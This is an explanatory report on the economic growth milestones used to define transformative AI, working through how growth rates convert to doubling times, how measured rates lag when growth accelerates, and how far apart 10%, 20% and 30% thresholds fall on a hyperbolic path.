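# Growth-Rate and Doubling-Time Thresholds for Transformative AI: How They Convert and How Far Apart They Fall When Growth Accelerates

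## Which growth milestones are used to define transformative AI?

Forecasters use "transformative AI" to mean artificial intelligence that changes the world about as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Because such a change is hard to date, they usually tie the term to a milestone in the growth of the world economy. Some use annual output growth of 20% or 30%, while others use output doubling within four years or within one. All of these are far above ordinary expectations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public, and the median respondent in every group expected US output to grow 2.5% a year. If growth keeps accelerating, the economy can reach these milestones years apart, even though they look similar when compared with 2.5% growth.

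### Output, growth rate and doubling time

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a blog post for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), describes two ways to calculate it. One is to multiply the number of people by their average income, and the other is to add up the value of all the goods and services they buy. Both give the same total because all that spending becomes somebody's income.

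The annual growth rate, r, is the percentage by which output exceeds its level one year earlier. The continuous growth rate, g, is the proportional rate of increase at a given instant. When growth is constant, g = ln(1 + r), so growth of 30% a year is a continuous rate of 26.2% (own arithmetic). Doubling time is the time output takes to double. Gross world product (GWP) has grown about 3% a year since 1900, which Davidson translates into a doubling every 20 to 30 years.

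Growth is exponential when the percentage growth rate stays constant. An economy of size 100 that grows 3% a year reaches 103, then 106.1, then 109.3, and each doubling takes 23.4 years (own arithmetic). The richest economies have grown at a roughly constant rate for a century and a half. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts growth in US output per person at about 2% a year since 1870.

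Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate itself rises. If the same economy grows 3% in the first year, then 4%, 5% and 6%, it reaches 103, 107.1, 112.5 and 119.2 (own arithmetic). If the rate keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the one before. World output seems to have grown this way over the very long run. In the data Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. *Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, shows the same pattern in doubling times. Counting from the year 0, successive doublings took about 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, with the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took longer, 20 years. The early figures are unreliable, and Davidson grants that growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE.

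Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth in which the growth rate rises as a power of output: g = a × Y^B, where Y is output, a is a constant, and B, the acceleration exponent, sets how strongly growth speeds up as output rises. If B = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. An economy whose first doubling takes 16 years needs 8 for the second, then 4, 2, 1, and half a year. The doubling times never add up to more than 32 years (own arithmetic), and at year 32 the equation gives infinite output. That date is the model's singularity, and τ is the number of years left before it. No real economy reaches infinite output, and Davidson lists infinite output in finite time among the standard objections to such models. The economy whose rate climbs by one percentage point a year has no singularity, because its output is finite at every date. Davidson's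 colleague David Roodman fitted a power law to GWP going back to 10,000 BCE, and its extrapolation reaches infinity by 2047.

In a semi-endogenous growth model, research produces the ideas that raise output, and each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research effort than the last. Growth therefore stays steady only as long as research effort keeps growing. Davidson uses this to explain why exponential growth in the number of researchers has produced only constant growth in income per person.

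### The milestones as their authors word them

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in a draft report on when it might arrive. Davidson quotes her definition as "AI which drives Gross World Product (GWP) to grow at ~20-30% per year". *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* gives her longer version, in which transformative AI is software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. Ten times today's 2% to 3% gives the 20% to 30%. Cotra adds that if the software arrives in year Y, "the entire world economy would more than double by year Y + 4".

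The proviso about use ties the milestone to what the software could do if firms adopted it wherever it was profitable, so slow adoption would hold back measured growth without changing Cotra's date.

Davidson uses the term "explosive growth", which the long report defines as "> 30% annual growth of gross world product (GWP)" and the blog post defines as 30% growth each year. Either way, the threshold is at the top of Cotra's range.

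In 2018, Christiano instead proposed a test for "slow takeoff", where takeoff is AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The test, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), requires world output to double over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano adds that an 8-year doubling should likewise precede a 2-year one. The test sets the order of these doublings but not their dates. AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, checked the general form of the pattern against historical estimates of GWP and found two apparent exceptions, both of which ended by 3000 BC.

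Forecasters have since used both the full test and parts of it. The forecasting platform Metaculus has collected probabilities for the full version in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) and for the 8-year-before-2-year version in *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). Kiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, kept only the slower doubling and gave it a deadline of 2050. The first one-year doubling is also used alone as a milestone, and it is by far the most demanding of the set because it requires 100% growth in a year.

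People do confuse annual doubling with lower thresholds. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan describes his bet with Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously. Barnett wins if, by the start of 2043, real GWP "exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak value for any single year". Yet Caplan also asks how GWP is "supposed to more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. That may be rhetoric, but doubling requires 100% growth, and Barnett needs only a little more than 30% to win.

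Several other growth percentages have been used as milestones. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) uses growth of 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses the first year in which world real GDP is 25% above its level in every earlier year. Informal wagers have used 10% a year. The lowest threshold is a 10-year average of 6%, used in Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020).

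The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026) sets a recent and carefully drafted threshold. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen made the bet with Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per capita in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is "at least 15% higher than the previous peak", meaning the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year before that quarter. The parties use official US Bureau of Economic Analysis data, and wait for the Bureau's third estimate if the result is between 14.5% and 15.5%. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems.

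### A speed, a year or a longer window

Cotra's phrase doesn't specify a period over which to measure the 20% to 30% growth, so it reads most naturally as an instantaneous rate. Davidson's "annual growth" can also be read that way, or it can mean that one year's output exceeds the previous year's by 30%. The bets and most of the Metaculus questions avoid this ambiguity by comparing published totals for one period with those for an earlier one, because somebody has to settle or score them. A doubling test instead fixes the amount of growth at 100% and limits the time it can take.

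| Milestone | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GWP growing about 20–30% a year | Cotra, in Davidson's quotation | A rate at an instant |
| GWP growing more than 30% a year | Davidson | A rate at an instant, or growth over one year |
| Real GWP above 130% of its previous peak year | Caplan | Growth over one year, counted from the peak |
| World real GDP 25% above every previous year | Metaculus | Growth over one year, counted from the peak |
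| US real GDP per capita 15% above its previous peak | *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | Growth over one year, counted from the peak |
| World output doubling in one year | Christiano, in AI Impacts' quotation | A doubling over one year, or 100% annual growth |
| World output doubling in four years | Kiely | A doubling over a four-year window |
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | Christiano, in AI Impacts' quotation | The order of two doublings |
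| Ten-year average GWP growth above 6% | Metaculus | Average growth over a ten-year window |

A few wagers use other measures. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by Caplan, describes a bet on the level of real GWP. Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, wins if real GWP reaches four times its 2024 value by the end of 2044. He also wins if it falls to half. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year, while 3% growth would bring GWP to about 1.8 times its starting value (own arithmetic). The bet pays the same whether GWP quadruples through two decades of steady growth or a late burst.

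Whether a year meets a growth threshold also depends on the starting point of the comparison. Suppose a catastrophe cut world output by a quarter and output then grew 30% in a year, which would bring it back to 97.5% of its old level (own arithmetic). That year would meet a plain 30% test but not Caplan's wording. Moll and MacAskill's group measured from the peak so that a rebound like the one after Covid could not settle the bet.

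A growth milestone also depends on whose output it measures. If the United States produced a quarter of world output and grew 15% while everyone else grew 3%, world output would grow 6% (own arithmetic). AI may well lift the leading economy first, in which case US growth could reach 15% while world growth was still far below that.

### Why 30% a year is not "doubling every 2–3 years"

Davidson explains explosive growth to general readers by saying that an economy growing 30% a year doubles every 2 to 3 years. This is right if growth is constant, which gives a doubling time of 2.6 years (own arithmetic). But Davidson's own argument for explosive growth makes constant growth unlikely. If AI systems can substitute for human researchers and workers, more ideas bring more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. This loop raises the growth rate for as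 long as it runs, so growth would pass through 30% instead of staying there.

"Doubling every 2–3 years" describes an economy that keeps growing at 30% a year, but when growth is accelerating, it is at 30% only for an instant. On a hyperbolic path with B = 1, when growth passes 30% a year, the doubling just completed has taken 3.8 years and the next will take 1.9 (own arithmetic). Neither falls between 2 and 3. Weaker acceleration brings them closer to the constant-growth figure. With B = 0.5, they are 3.2 and 2.2 years.

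Cotra's four-year remark makes the same simplification, but here it overestimates the doubling time. Output growing at a constant 20% a year multiplies by 2.07 in four years, so 20% is about the lowest constant rate that makes the remark true. If growth keeps rising after it reaches 20%, output doubles sooner. With B = 1, doubling takes 2.7 years, compared with 3.8 years at constant growth (own arithmetic).

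Two forecasters who agree on the path of the economy could still give dates ten years apart if they use different milestones. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* applies Cotra's definition to the median trajectory of Roodman's model and, reading the doubling off a chart, dates transformative AI to about 2037. The power law reaches infinity in 2047.

So to compare forecasts, we need to know when two of these wordings are equivalent, meaning that an economy that meets either one also meets the other. Where they are not equivalent, we need to know when the choice between them changes the forecast date, and by how many years.

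## How is a growth rate converted into a doubling time?

When growth is constant, a growth rate and a doubling time describe the same path, and a short formula turns either one into the other. An annual growth rate of r multiplies output by 1 + r every year, so after t years output has grown by a factor of (1 + r)^t. The doubling time D is the value of t at which that factor equals 2:

(1 + r)^D = 2

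Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives D × ln(1 + r) = ln 2, and therefore

D = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

At 30% growth, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 1.3 is 0.262, so D is 2.64 years. To go the other way, take the D-th root of both sides of the first equation:

r = 2^(1/D) − 1

The fourth root of 2 is 1.189, so an economy that doubles every four years grows 18.9% a year (own arithmetic).

The fraction in "2.64 years" assumes that output grows smoothly within each year. *Preliminaries*, a teaching chapter on interest and growth rates, notes that when a bank adds interest once a year, the formula strictly holds only for whole numbers of years, and the last part-year earns simple interest. An account paying 30% would then double after 2.61 years (own arithmetic). World output doesn't grow in yearly installments, so the smooth version is the natural one to use.

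### Annual and continuous rates

The same chapter follows $5,000 invested at 4.5% for two years. If the bank adds interest once a year, the balance reaches $5,460.13. Daily compounding gives $5,470.84, and continuous compounding, where interest starts earning interest the instant it accrues, gives $5,470.87. Compounding more often always helps the investor, but the benefit soon runs out, and the limit is the exponential function. At a continuous rate g, output after t years is e^(gt) times its starting value. Setting e^(gD) equal to 2 gives a simpler doubling formula:

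D = ln 2 / g

The continuous rate g and the annual rate r must give the same growth over one year, so e^g = 1 + r and g = ln(1 + r).

The choice of compounding convention makes little difference at 4.5% but a large one at 100%. A 100% annual rate multiplies output by 2 if applied in a single step, by 2.25 in two steps of 50%, by 2.61 in twelve monthly steps, and by e, about 2.72, if compounded continuously. So if "100% growth" is a continuous rate, output rises 172% in a year and doubles in a little over eight months. An economy that exactly doubles in a year has a continuous rate of only 69.3%. Confusing the two kinds of rate matters less when growth is slower. A continuous rate of 30% is equivalent to annual growth of 35.0%, and a continuous rate of 3% to 3.05%, a negligible difference (own arithmetic).

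Official output figures use annual rates. According to the World Bank's *Methodologies*, the Bank calculates the change from one period to the next as a proportion of the earlier period. It uses continuous rates for population and the labour force, and warns that these do not match the annual rate of change. It treats economic data differently because, although continuous growth may be more realistic, statisticians measure most economic activity only at intervals. For a long series, the Bank fits a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly values, then converts the slope, ln(1 + r), back to r before publishing. A bet that relies on published output therefore depends on r, while growth-model equations usually produce g.

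According to *Preliminaries*, economists generally prefer continuous rates because they can compute one by subtracting two logarithms and because the yearly rates average to the rate over the whole period. The chapter's example is a country whose GDP goes from $100 million to $130 million and then to $135 million. Its annual growth rates are 30% and 3.8%, which average 16.9%, but a constant annual rate of 16.2% would take GDP from $100 million to $135 million in two years. The continuous rates, 26.2% and 3.8%, average 15.0%, which is the continuous rate over the whole period.

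A difference like this could decide the outcome of a question about average growth, such as Metaculus' 6% over ten years. Nine years of 3% growth followed by one year of 33% have an arithmetic mean of 6% but a compound average of 5.7% (own arithmetic).

### The rules of 69.3, 70 and 72

To estimate a doubling time without a calculator, people divide 69.3, 70 or 72 by the percentage growth rate. The number 69.3 is 100 × ln 2, so it is exact for continuous rates. For an annual rate r, it gives too short a time because ln(1 + r) is smaller than r. When r is small, r / ln(1 + r) is close to 1 + r/2, so the right number to divide is about 69.3 × (1 + r/2), which is 70.0 at 2% growth and 72.1 at 8% (own arithmetic). The rule of 70 is therefore most accurate near 2%, and the rule of 72 near 8%.

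The number to divide by the percentage growth rate rises by about one for every three percentage points of growth. Stanford's *The Rule of 72*, a handout for a business course for engineers, recommends this adjustment, starting from 72 at 8%. At 20% growth it uses 76, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 years. The adjustment still works at 30%, where the number is 79.3 and the doubling time is 2.64 years (own arithmetic).

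Explanations of these rules sometimes mix the two kinds of rate. Howard Wainer's *How the Rule of 72 Can Provide Guidance to Advance Your Wealth*, an article in the statistics magazine Chance, gives ln 2 / r in a footnote as the exact doubling time for an interest rate r, and adds that 69.3 would be slightly more accurate than 72. Both statements are true for continuous compounding, but when interest is added once a year, 72 is more accurate for his own examples of 6% and 9%. At 6%, 72 gives 12 years, 69.3 gives 11.6, and the exact time is 11.9 (own arithmetic).

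Economics courses tend to estimate doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, which works well at the rates economies normally grow. eCampusOntario's *The “Rule of 70” and Differences in Growth Rates* applies this rule to income growing at 9% a year and gets roughly 7.7 years, while the exact figure is 8.04. The textbook calls the rule an approximation, and it becomes less accurate at the higher growth rates in forecasts of transformative AI.

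| Annual rate (r) | Continuous rate (g) | Exact doubling time, years | Rule of 70, years | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.96% | 23.4 | 23.3 | −0.5% |
| 10% | 9.53% | 7.27 | 7.0 | −3.7% |
| 15% | 13.98% | 4.96 | 4.67 | −5.9% |
| 20% | 18.23% | 3.80 | 3.5 | −7.9% |
| 30% | 26.24% | 2.64 | 2.33 | −11.7% |
| 100% | 69.31% | 1.00 | 0.70 | −30% |

All the figures in the table are this report's own calculations. At 3% growth, the rule of 70 underestimates the 23-year doubling time by about six weeks, far less than the error that uncertainty in the growth rate itself would cause. At 100% growth, doubling takes one year, but the rule of 70 gives 0.70 years. The rule of 72 is hardly better, at 0.72 years.

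The rule of 70 understates the doubling time by about 0.3 years at growth rates from 10% to 100%. This error is a larger share of the doubling time at high rates because the doubling time is shorter. Adding 0.3 years to the rule's answer brings it within 0.03 years of the exact figure across this range (own arithmetic).

### From a doubling time back to a rate

Christiano's tests for the speed of takeoff use doublings over eight, four, two and one years. Each of these corresponds to one constant growth rate (own arithmetic):

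| Doubling time | Annual rate (r) | Continuous rate (g) | Rule of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9.1% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 4 years | 18.9% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 34.7% | 35% |
| 1 year | 100% | 69.3% | 70% |

Dividing 70 by a doubling time in years, which is the rule of 70 in reverse, gives nearly the exact continuous growth rate in percent, because 70 is close to 69.3. Treating the result as an annual rate sets the threshold too low. For a one-year doubling the rule gives 70%, but an economy growing 70% a year takes 1.3 years to double. For a four-year doubling it gives 17.5%, but four years of growth at that annual rate raise output by 91%, which is short of a doubling (own arithmetic).

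Halving the doubling time doubles the continuous rate but more than doubles the annual rate. For example, shortening the doubling time from two years to one raises annual growth from 41.4% to 100%. "Twice as fast" is therefore ambiguous at these speeds unless the forecaster names the measure. These conversions assume that the rate stays constant throughout the doubling. When growth is accelerating, the result also depends on the measurement period.

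### Checking the published pairings

Davidson gives a doubling time of 20 to 30 years for growth of about 3%. Those times correspond to rates of 3.5% down to 2.3%, so 3% growth falls towards the short end of the range. His blog post also gives the current doubling time as roughly 30 years, which is too long for 3% growth and for recent growth. The International Monetary Fund's figures, reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), are 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast 3.1% for 2026, which correspond to doubling times of 20.1 and 22.7 years (own arithmetic).

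Other writers have adopted Davidson's pairing of 30% growth with a doubling every 2 to 3 years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which is sceptical that growth could stay at 30%, uses the pairing to explain the definition it attributes to Davidson and to the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Doubling every three years takes 26.0% growth and doubling every two years takes 41.4%, so readers could not work out the 30% threshold from the doubling times alone. Metaculus' 25% milestone is just outside the range, at 3.1 years (own arithmetic).

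Cotra's annual growth rate of 20–30% converts to a doubling time of 3.8 to 2.6 years. Her four-year doubling corresponds to 18.9% annual growth, slightly below that range (our calculation).

Davidson's description of explosive growth as "ten times faster" is less exact. Going from 3% to 30% multiplies the annual rate by ten, but it shortens the doubling time from 23.4 years to 2.64, a factor of 8.9. Davidson writes that ten years' worth of economic growth would be crammed into one. Ten years at 3% raise output by 34.4%, so one year at 30% falls a little short. The gap is larger for the claim that ten years of explosive growth would bring as much economic progress as the last hundred. Output grows 13.8-fold in ten years at 30% and 19.2-fold in a hundred years at 3%, so matching the century of growth would take 11.3 years at 30% (own arithmetic). Davidson's argument needs only a rough sense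 of scale, so these differences don't weaken it. To get growth exactly ten times as fast as 3%, a forecaster would multiply the continuous rate by ten, which gives an annual rate of 34.4%.

### Total output and output per head

Some milestones measure total output and others measure output per person. Total output is population times output per person, so the yearly growth factors of the two multiply and their continuous growth rates add. World Report Now's *Population growth by country*, which uses World Bank data, puts world population growth at 0.91% in 2025.

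At ordinary growth rates, total output doubles much sooner than output per person. If total output grows 3% a year, output per person grows about 2.1%. Total output then doubles in 23.4 years and output per person in 33.8, more than ten years later. At 30% total growth, output per person grows 28.8%, and the doubling times are 2.64 and 2.74 years, about five weeks apart. When total output doubles in a year, output per person doubles about five days later (own arithmetic).

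A threshold of 30% growth is therefore nearly the same for total output as for output per person, but the baselines differ. Growth of 30% is ten times a 3% baseline for total output and fifteen times the 2% that Davidson gives for US output per person since 1870. The bet between MacAskill's and Moll's groups uses a threshold of 15% per person, which would correspond to total growth of about 16% if the US population grew at the world's 0.91% (own arithmetic).

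These differences are small only while population growth stays near its present rate and only humans count as people. If official statistics counted AI systems as people and their number doubled every year, total output could double every year without any rise in output per head. The bet counts only humans, so this would not affect its result.

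## What does a measured growth rate show when growth is speeding up?

When growth is constant, a growth rate converts into a doubling time because the rate is the same at every moment. When growth is speeding up, each measure reflects the rate at a different time. An instantaneous rate reflects growth today, growth over the past year reflects the rate about six months ago, and a doubling that took four years reflects the rate about two years ago. If an economy's continuous growth rate has reached 20% and rises by two percentage points every year, its last doubling took 4.5 years and its next will take 3.0, while the constant-growth formula gives 3.5 (own arithmetic).

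### The half-window rule

Suppose the continuous rate rises in a straight line, by c each year, and has reached g today. One year ago it was g − c, and D years ago it was g − cD. Continuous rates add up over time, so the average over the last D years multiplied by D gives the total growth of output in logarithms. On a straight line, the average lies halfway between the two ends:

average rate over the last D years = g − cD/2

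The rate had exactly this value D/2 years ago. The growth rate measured over a window therefore equals the rate at the window's midpoint and lags the current rate by half the window's length.

If the growth rate rises two points a year, the rate measured over the past year is one point below the current rate, and the rate measured over the past four years is four points below it. If the growth rate rises six points a year, the one-year measurement is three points too low. In both cases the one-year measurement is six months behind, because the delay depends only on the length of the window.

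An economy that starts at a continuous rate of 3% and gains two points a year reaches 23% after ten years. Four ways of measuring its growth at that date give very different answers (own arithmetic):

| Measure at the end of year 10 | Moment it describes | Continuous rate | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at that instant | Year 10 | 23% | 25.9% |
| Growth over the past year | Year 9.5 | 22% | 24.6% |
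| Average over the past four years | Year 8 | 19% | 20.9% |
| Average over the past ten years | Year 5 | 13% | 13.9% |

The same economy's instantaneous growth rate passes 30% a year, equivalent to a continuous rate of 26.2%, after 11.6 years. Its growth over the past year passes 30% after 12.1 years, and its average over the past four years does so after 13.6. A forward-looking window passes the threshold early instead. Cotra's remark that output would more than double within four years of the software's arrival therefore describes the growth rate about two years after it arrives.

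The rule is exact only when the growth rate rises in a straight line. If the rise itself speeds up, as it does on a hyperbolic path, the delay is a little shorter. With B = 1, at the moment growth passes 30%, the delay is 0.48 years for a one-year window and 1.76 years for a four-year window, compared with 0.5 and 2 under the rule. An abrupt start to the acceleration matters more for long windows. If growth stays at 3% for decades and then begins to gain two points a year, it passes 6% after 1.4 years. Its ten-year average, the measure Metaculus uses, passes 6% about 3.9 years later, when the economy is growing at nearly 15% a year (own arithmetic).

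### Calendar-year growth centres on 1 January

Official growth for 2025 compares average output in 2025 with average output in 2024, so it describes growth centered on 1 January 2025. In effect, it compares each day of 2025 with the same day a year earlier. For 1 March 2025, the midpoint between the two dates is the end of August 2024. Across all days of 2025, the midpoints run from July 2024 to the end of June 2025, and their average is 1 January 2025. Half the weight in "2025 growth" falls on growth that took place during 2024.

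The International Monetary Fund publishes several growth figures for the same year, each centred on a different date. The first chapter of its April outlook (IMF, 2026) puts world growth in 2025 at 3.4% for the calendar year, 3.3% for the fourth quarter over the fourth quarter of 2024, and an annualised 3.9% for the fourth quarter alone. These figures are close together because world growth had no strong trend. The last column of the table shows how far apart they would be if growth passed 30% a year on 1 January and the continuous rate gained two points a year (own arithmetic).

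| Measure | IMF figure for 2025 | Date it centres on | On the accelerating path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year over calendar year | 3.4% | 1 January | 30.0% |
| Fourth quarter over fourth quarter | 3.3% | mid-May | 31.0% |
| Fourth quarter over third, annualised | 3.9% | 1 October | 32.0% |

A growth measure centred later is closer to the present but harder to estimate early. In October 2025 the IMF expected fourth-quarter-over-fourth-quarter growth of 2.6%, according to Mint's *Trade tensions weigh on IMF’s outlook for global economy* (2025). Six months later it put the figure at 3.3%, while its calendar-year figure rose only from 3.2% to 3.4%. Part of the reason is that growth after 1 July carries three-eighths of the weight in the fourth-quarter comparison but one-eighth in a calendar-year figure.

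Measured world growth also depends on how countries are weighted. The IMF's headline figure weights them by purchasing power parity, which values output by what money buys in each country. At market exchange rates, world growth in 2025 was 2.9%. The IMF's growth figures for advanced economies and the rest of the world imply that advanced economies carry roughly 40% of the weight at purchasing power parity and just under 60% at market rates. If advanced economies grew 30% while the rest of the world grew 4%, world growth would be about 14% on the headline measure and about 19% at market rates (own arithmetic).

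### How late would a threshold be recognised?

A calendar-year figure is already a year behind when the year ends, and publication adds to the delay. The World Bank issues the earliest estimate. Its mid-January 2026 report put 2025 growth at 2.7% (Chotimah, 2026, *World Bank Expects 2026 Global GDP Growth at 2.6%*). The IMF releases its full database twice a year, usually in April and October, according to its *World Economic Outlook (WEO) Frequently Asked Questions*. Its January and July updates contain only revised projections for selected economies.

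The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) came out on 14 April and used information available up to 1 April. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) added 2025 national accounts for countries and aggregates to the Bank's main database on 1 July. The Bank released the 2024 accounts in its *World Development Indicators, July 2025 update* (2025).

Suppose growth passes 30% a year on 1 July 2040 and the continuous rate keeps gaining two points a year. Growth for 2040 centres on 1 January, when the rate was lower, and comes out at 28.7%. Growth for 2041 comes out at 31.3%, but nobody can publish a complete figure before 2042. On the present schedule, the World Bank's first estimate would follow the crossing by 18.5 months, the IMF's April database by 21.5 months and the World Bank's July database by two years. The delay varies with the date of the crossing, because a rate that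 passes the threshold just after 1 January has to wait for the next year's figure (own arithmetic):

| Publication | Usual date | Shortest delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank's January report | mid-January | 12.5 months | 24.5 months |
| IMF's April database | mid-April | 15.5 months | 27.5 months |
| World Bank's July database | 1 July | 18 months | 30 months |

When the IMF published the 2041 figure in April 2042, the economy would already be growing at about 35% a year. If it had instead followed a hyperbolic path with B = 1 that also passed 30% in July 2040, it would be growing at about 64% a year (own arithmetic).

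These delays apply to a bet or forecasting question that waits for the official annual figure. Economists would see the acceleration sooner. Quarterly growth centres on the boundary between two quarters, so it is only three months behind when the later quarter ends, although the quarterly data behind the IMF's world figure cover only about 90% of world output. The IMF also projects each year's growth before the year ends. Its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected 3.2% growth for 2025, close to later estimates.

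Official figures can also change after they are first published, even those the IMF marks as "actual". The IMF raised its figure for 2025 growth from 3.2% to 3.4% in April 2026, and by October 2026 it stood at 3.5%, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). Revisions may well be larger when growth is fast. For example, the IMF raised its figure for India's 2025 growth by one percentage point, to 7.6%, between October 2025 and April 2026.

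If the rate gains two points a year, a revision of 0.3 points moves the estimated crossing by about eight weeks (own arithmetic). In a test that uses calendar years, the same revision usually changes nothing, but it can move the date by a whole year if growth is near the threshold. A question therefore needs to specify which edition of the data will settle it, as MacAskill's and Moll's groups did by waiting for the Bureau's third estimate when the result is close.

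### Growth above the previous peak

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as annual real GWP "exceeding 130% of its maximum value over all previous years". If the economy grows every year, this means 30% growth from one calendar year to the next. Erdil and Besiroglu consider their definition consistent with Davidson's threshold. But Davidson's wording allows an instantaneous growth rate, whereas theirs requires two completed years and is subject to the delays of annual data.

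Erdil and Besiroglu's definition measures growth from the previous peak, so, like Caplan's bet, it doesn't count a rebound after a slump. During the pandemic, world output fell 2.7% in 2020 and grew 6.6% in 2021, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). If 2019 output is 100, then 2020 is 97.3 and 2021 is 103.7. Growth in 2021 looks like twice the usual rate, but output was only 3.7% above its previous peak, or 1.8% a year over the two years (own arithmetic). With a 6% threshold, 2021 would have passed a one-year test based on plain annual growth but failed one that measured growth from the previous peak.

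The same two years show why it is risky to correct a measured rate for its lag, since the correction needs an estimate of how fast growth is speeding up. The growth rate rose by 9.3 points between 2020 and 2021, and another rise of that size would put it at 15.9% on 1 January 2022. The IMF's figure for 2022, which centres on that date, is 3.8%. A longer window would have smoothed out the slump and the rebound, but it would also have lengthened the lag.

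Applying the peak test also requires a series of output levels. The IMF doesn't publish world output at constant prices in a common currency, so anyone using its data has to build the levels by compounding yearly growth rates, as above. The dollar values it does publish also reflect inflation and exchange-rate movements. In the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), world output at market exchange rates rises 14.2%, from $86.2 trillion in 2020 to $98.4 trillion in 2021, while real growth on the same weights was 6.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this problem by specifying real output. They also require statistical agencies to measure it at least as well as those in today's frontier economies do, including by counting new products and using "adequate sampling intervals", though they don't say how short the intervals should be.

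A single year above the threshold meets the definition, so it covers a temporary burst as well as lasting acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI cheaply automates 90% of tasks and the remaining 10% hold back production. With fairly strong bottlenecks, output still rises 100-fold. They argue that such an increase would probably cause explosive growth, even if growth later returned to normal, unless it took much longer than a decade. At 30% a year, a 100-fold increase takes 17.6 years, so any faster increase would include at least one year above 30% (own arithmetic).

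## How many years separate 10%, 20% and 30% growth on a hyperbolic path?

On a hyperbolic path, most of the time between 10% and 30% growth passes before growth reaches 20%. If growth speeds up as strongly as it has on average over the past 12,000 years, 10% and 20% fall about nine years apart, and 20% and 30% about three. If the growth rate doubles every time output doubles, the gaps shrink to 5 and 1.7 years (own arithmetic). All these figures come from one formula, which follows from the law that defines hyperbolic growth, g = a × Y^B.

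### From the growth law to a gap in years

Under this law, a 1% rise in output Y raises the growth rate g by about B%. Output rises by a proportion g each year, so the growth rate rises by a proportion B × g each year. To get the same result with calculus, differentiate the law with respect to time:

dg/dt = a × B × Y^(B−1) × dY/dt

Output increases by dY/dt = g × Y, and a × Y^B is g itself, so this simplifies to

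dg/dt = B × g²

The continuous growth rate rises in proportion to its own square, so when it is twice as high, it rises four times as fast. With B = 0.55, it gains 0.5 percentage points a year when annual growth is 10%, 1.8 points at 20%, and 3.8 points at 30% (own arithmetic).

The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, behaves more simply. Its derivative is −(dg/dt)/g², which equals −B, so 1/g falls by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, growth is infinite and the path has arrived at its singularity. With τ years still to go, 1/g must equal B × τ, and so

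g = 1/(B × τ)

A growth rate g therefore occurs 1/(B × g) years before the singularity. Subtracting one such date from another gives the gap between two thresholds g1 and g2:

gap = (1/B) × (1/g1 − 1/g2)

For continuous growth rates of 10% and 20%, 1/g is 10 and 5, so the two thresholds are 5/B years apart. The 20% and 30% thresholds are 1.67/B years apart (own arithmetic).

The gap formula does not include the constant a, the size of the economy or the date of the singularity. Two forecasters who use the same B will therefore agree on the gaps even if they disagree by decades about when growth will take off.

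### What does B measure?

B determines how much the economy must grow before its growth rate doubles. If output must rise by a factor of f, then f^B = 2, so B = ln 2 / ln f. If B = 0, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used GWP figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019 to estimate B, and his preferred value is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold, since ln 2 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.55 (own arithmetic).

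The same exponent determines how fast output rises as the singularity approaches. Combining g = a × Y^B with g = 1/(B × τ) gives output proportional to τ^(−1/B). Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), extends a fitted line to a singularity in 2047. GWP on that line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Output rises about 61-fold while the time left falls from ten years to one, so B = ln 10 / ln 61, or about 0.56 (own arithmetic).

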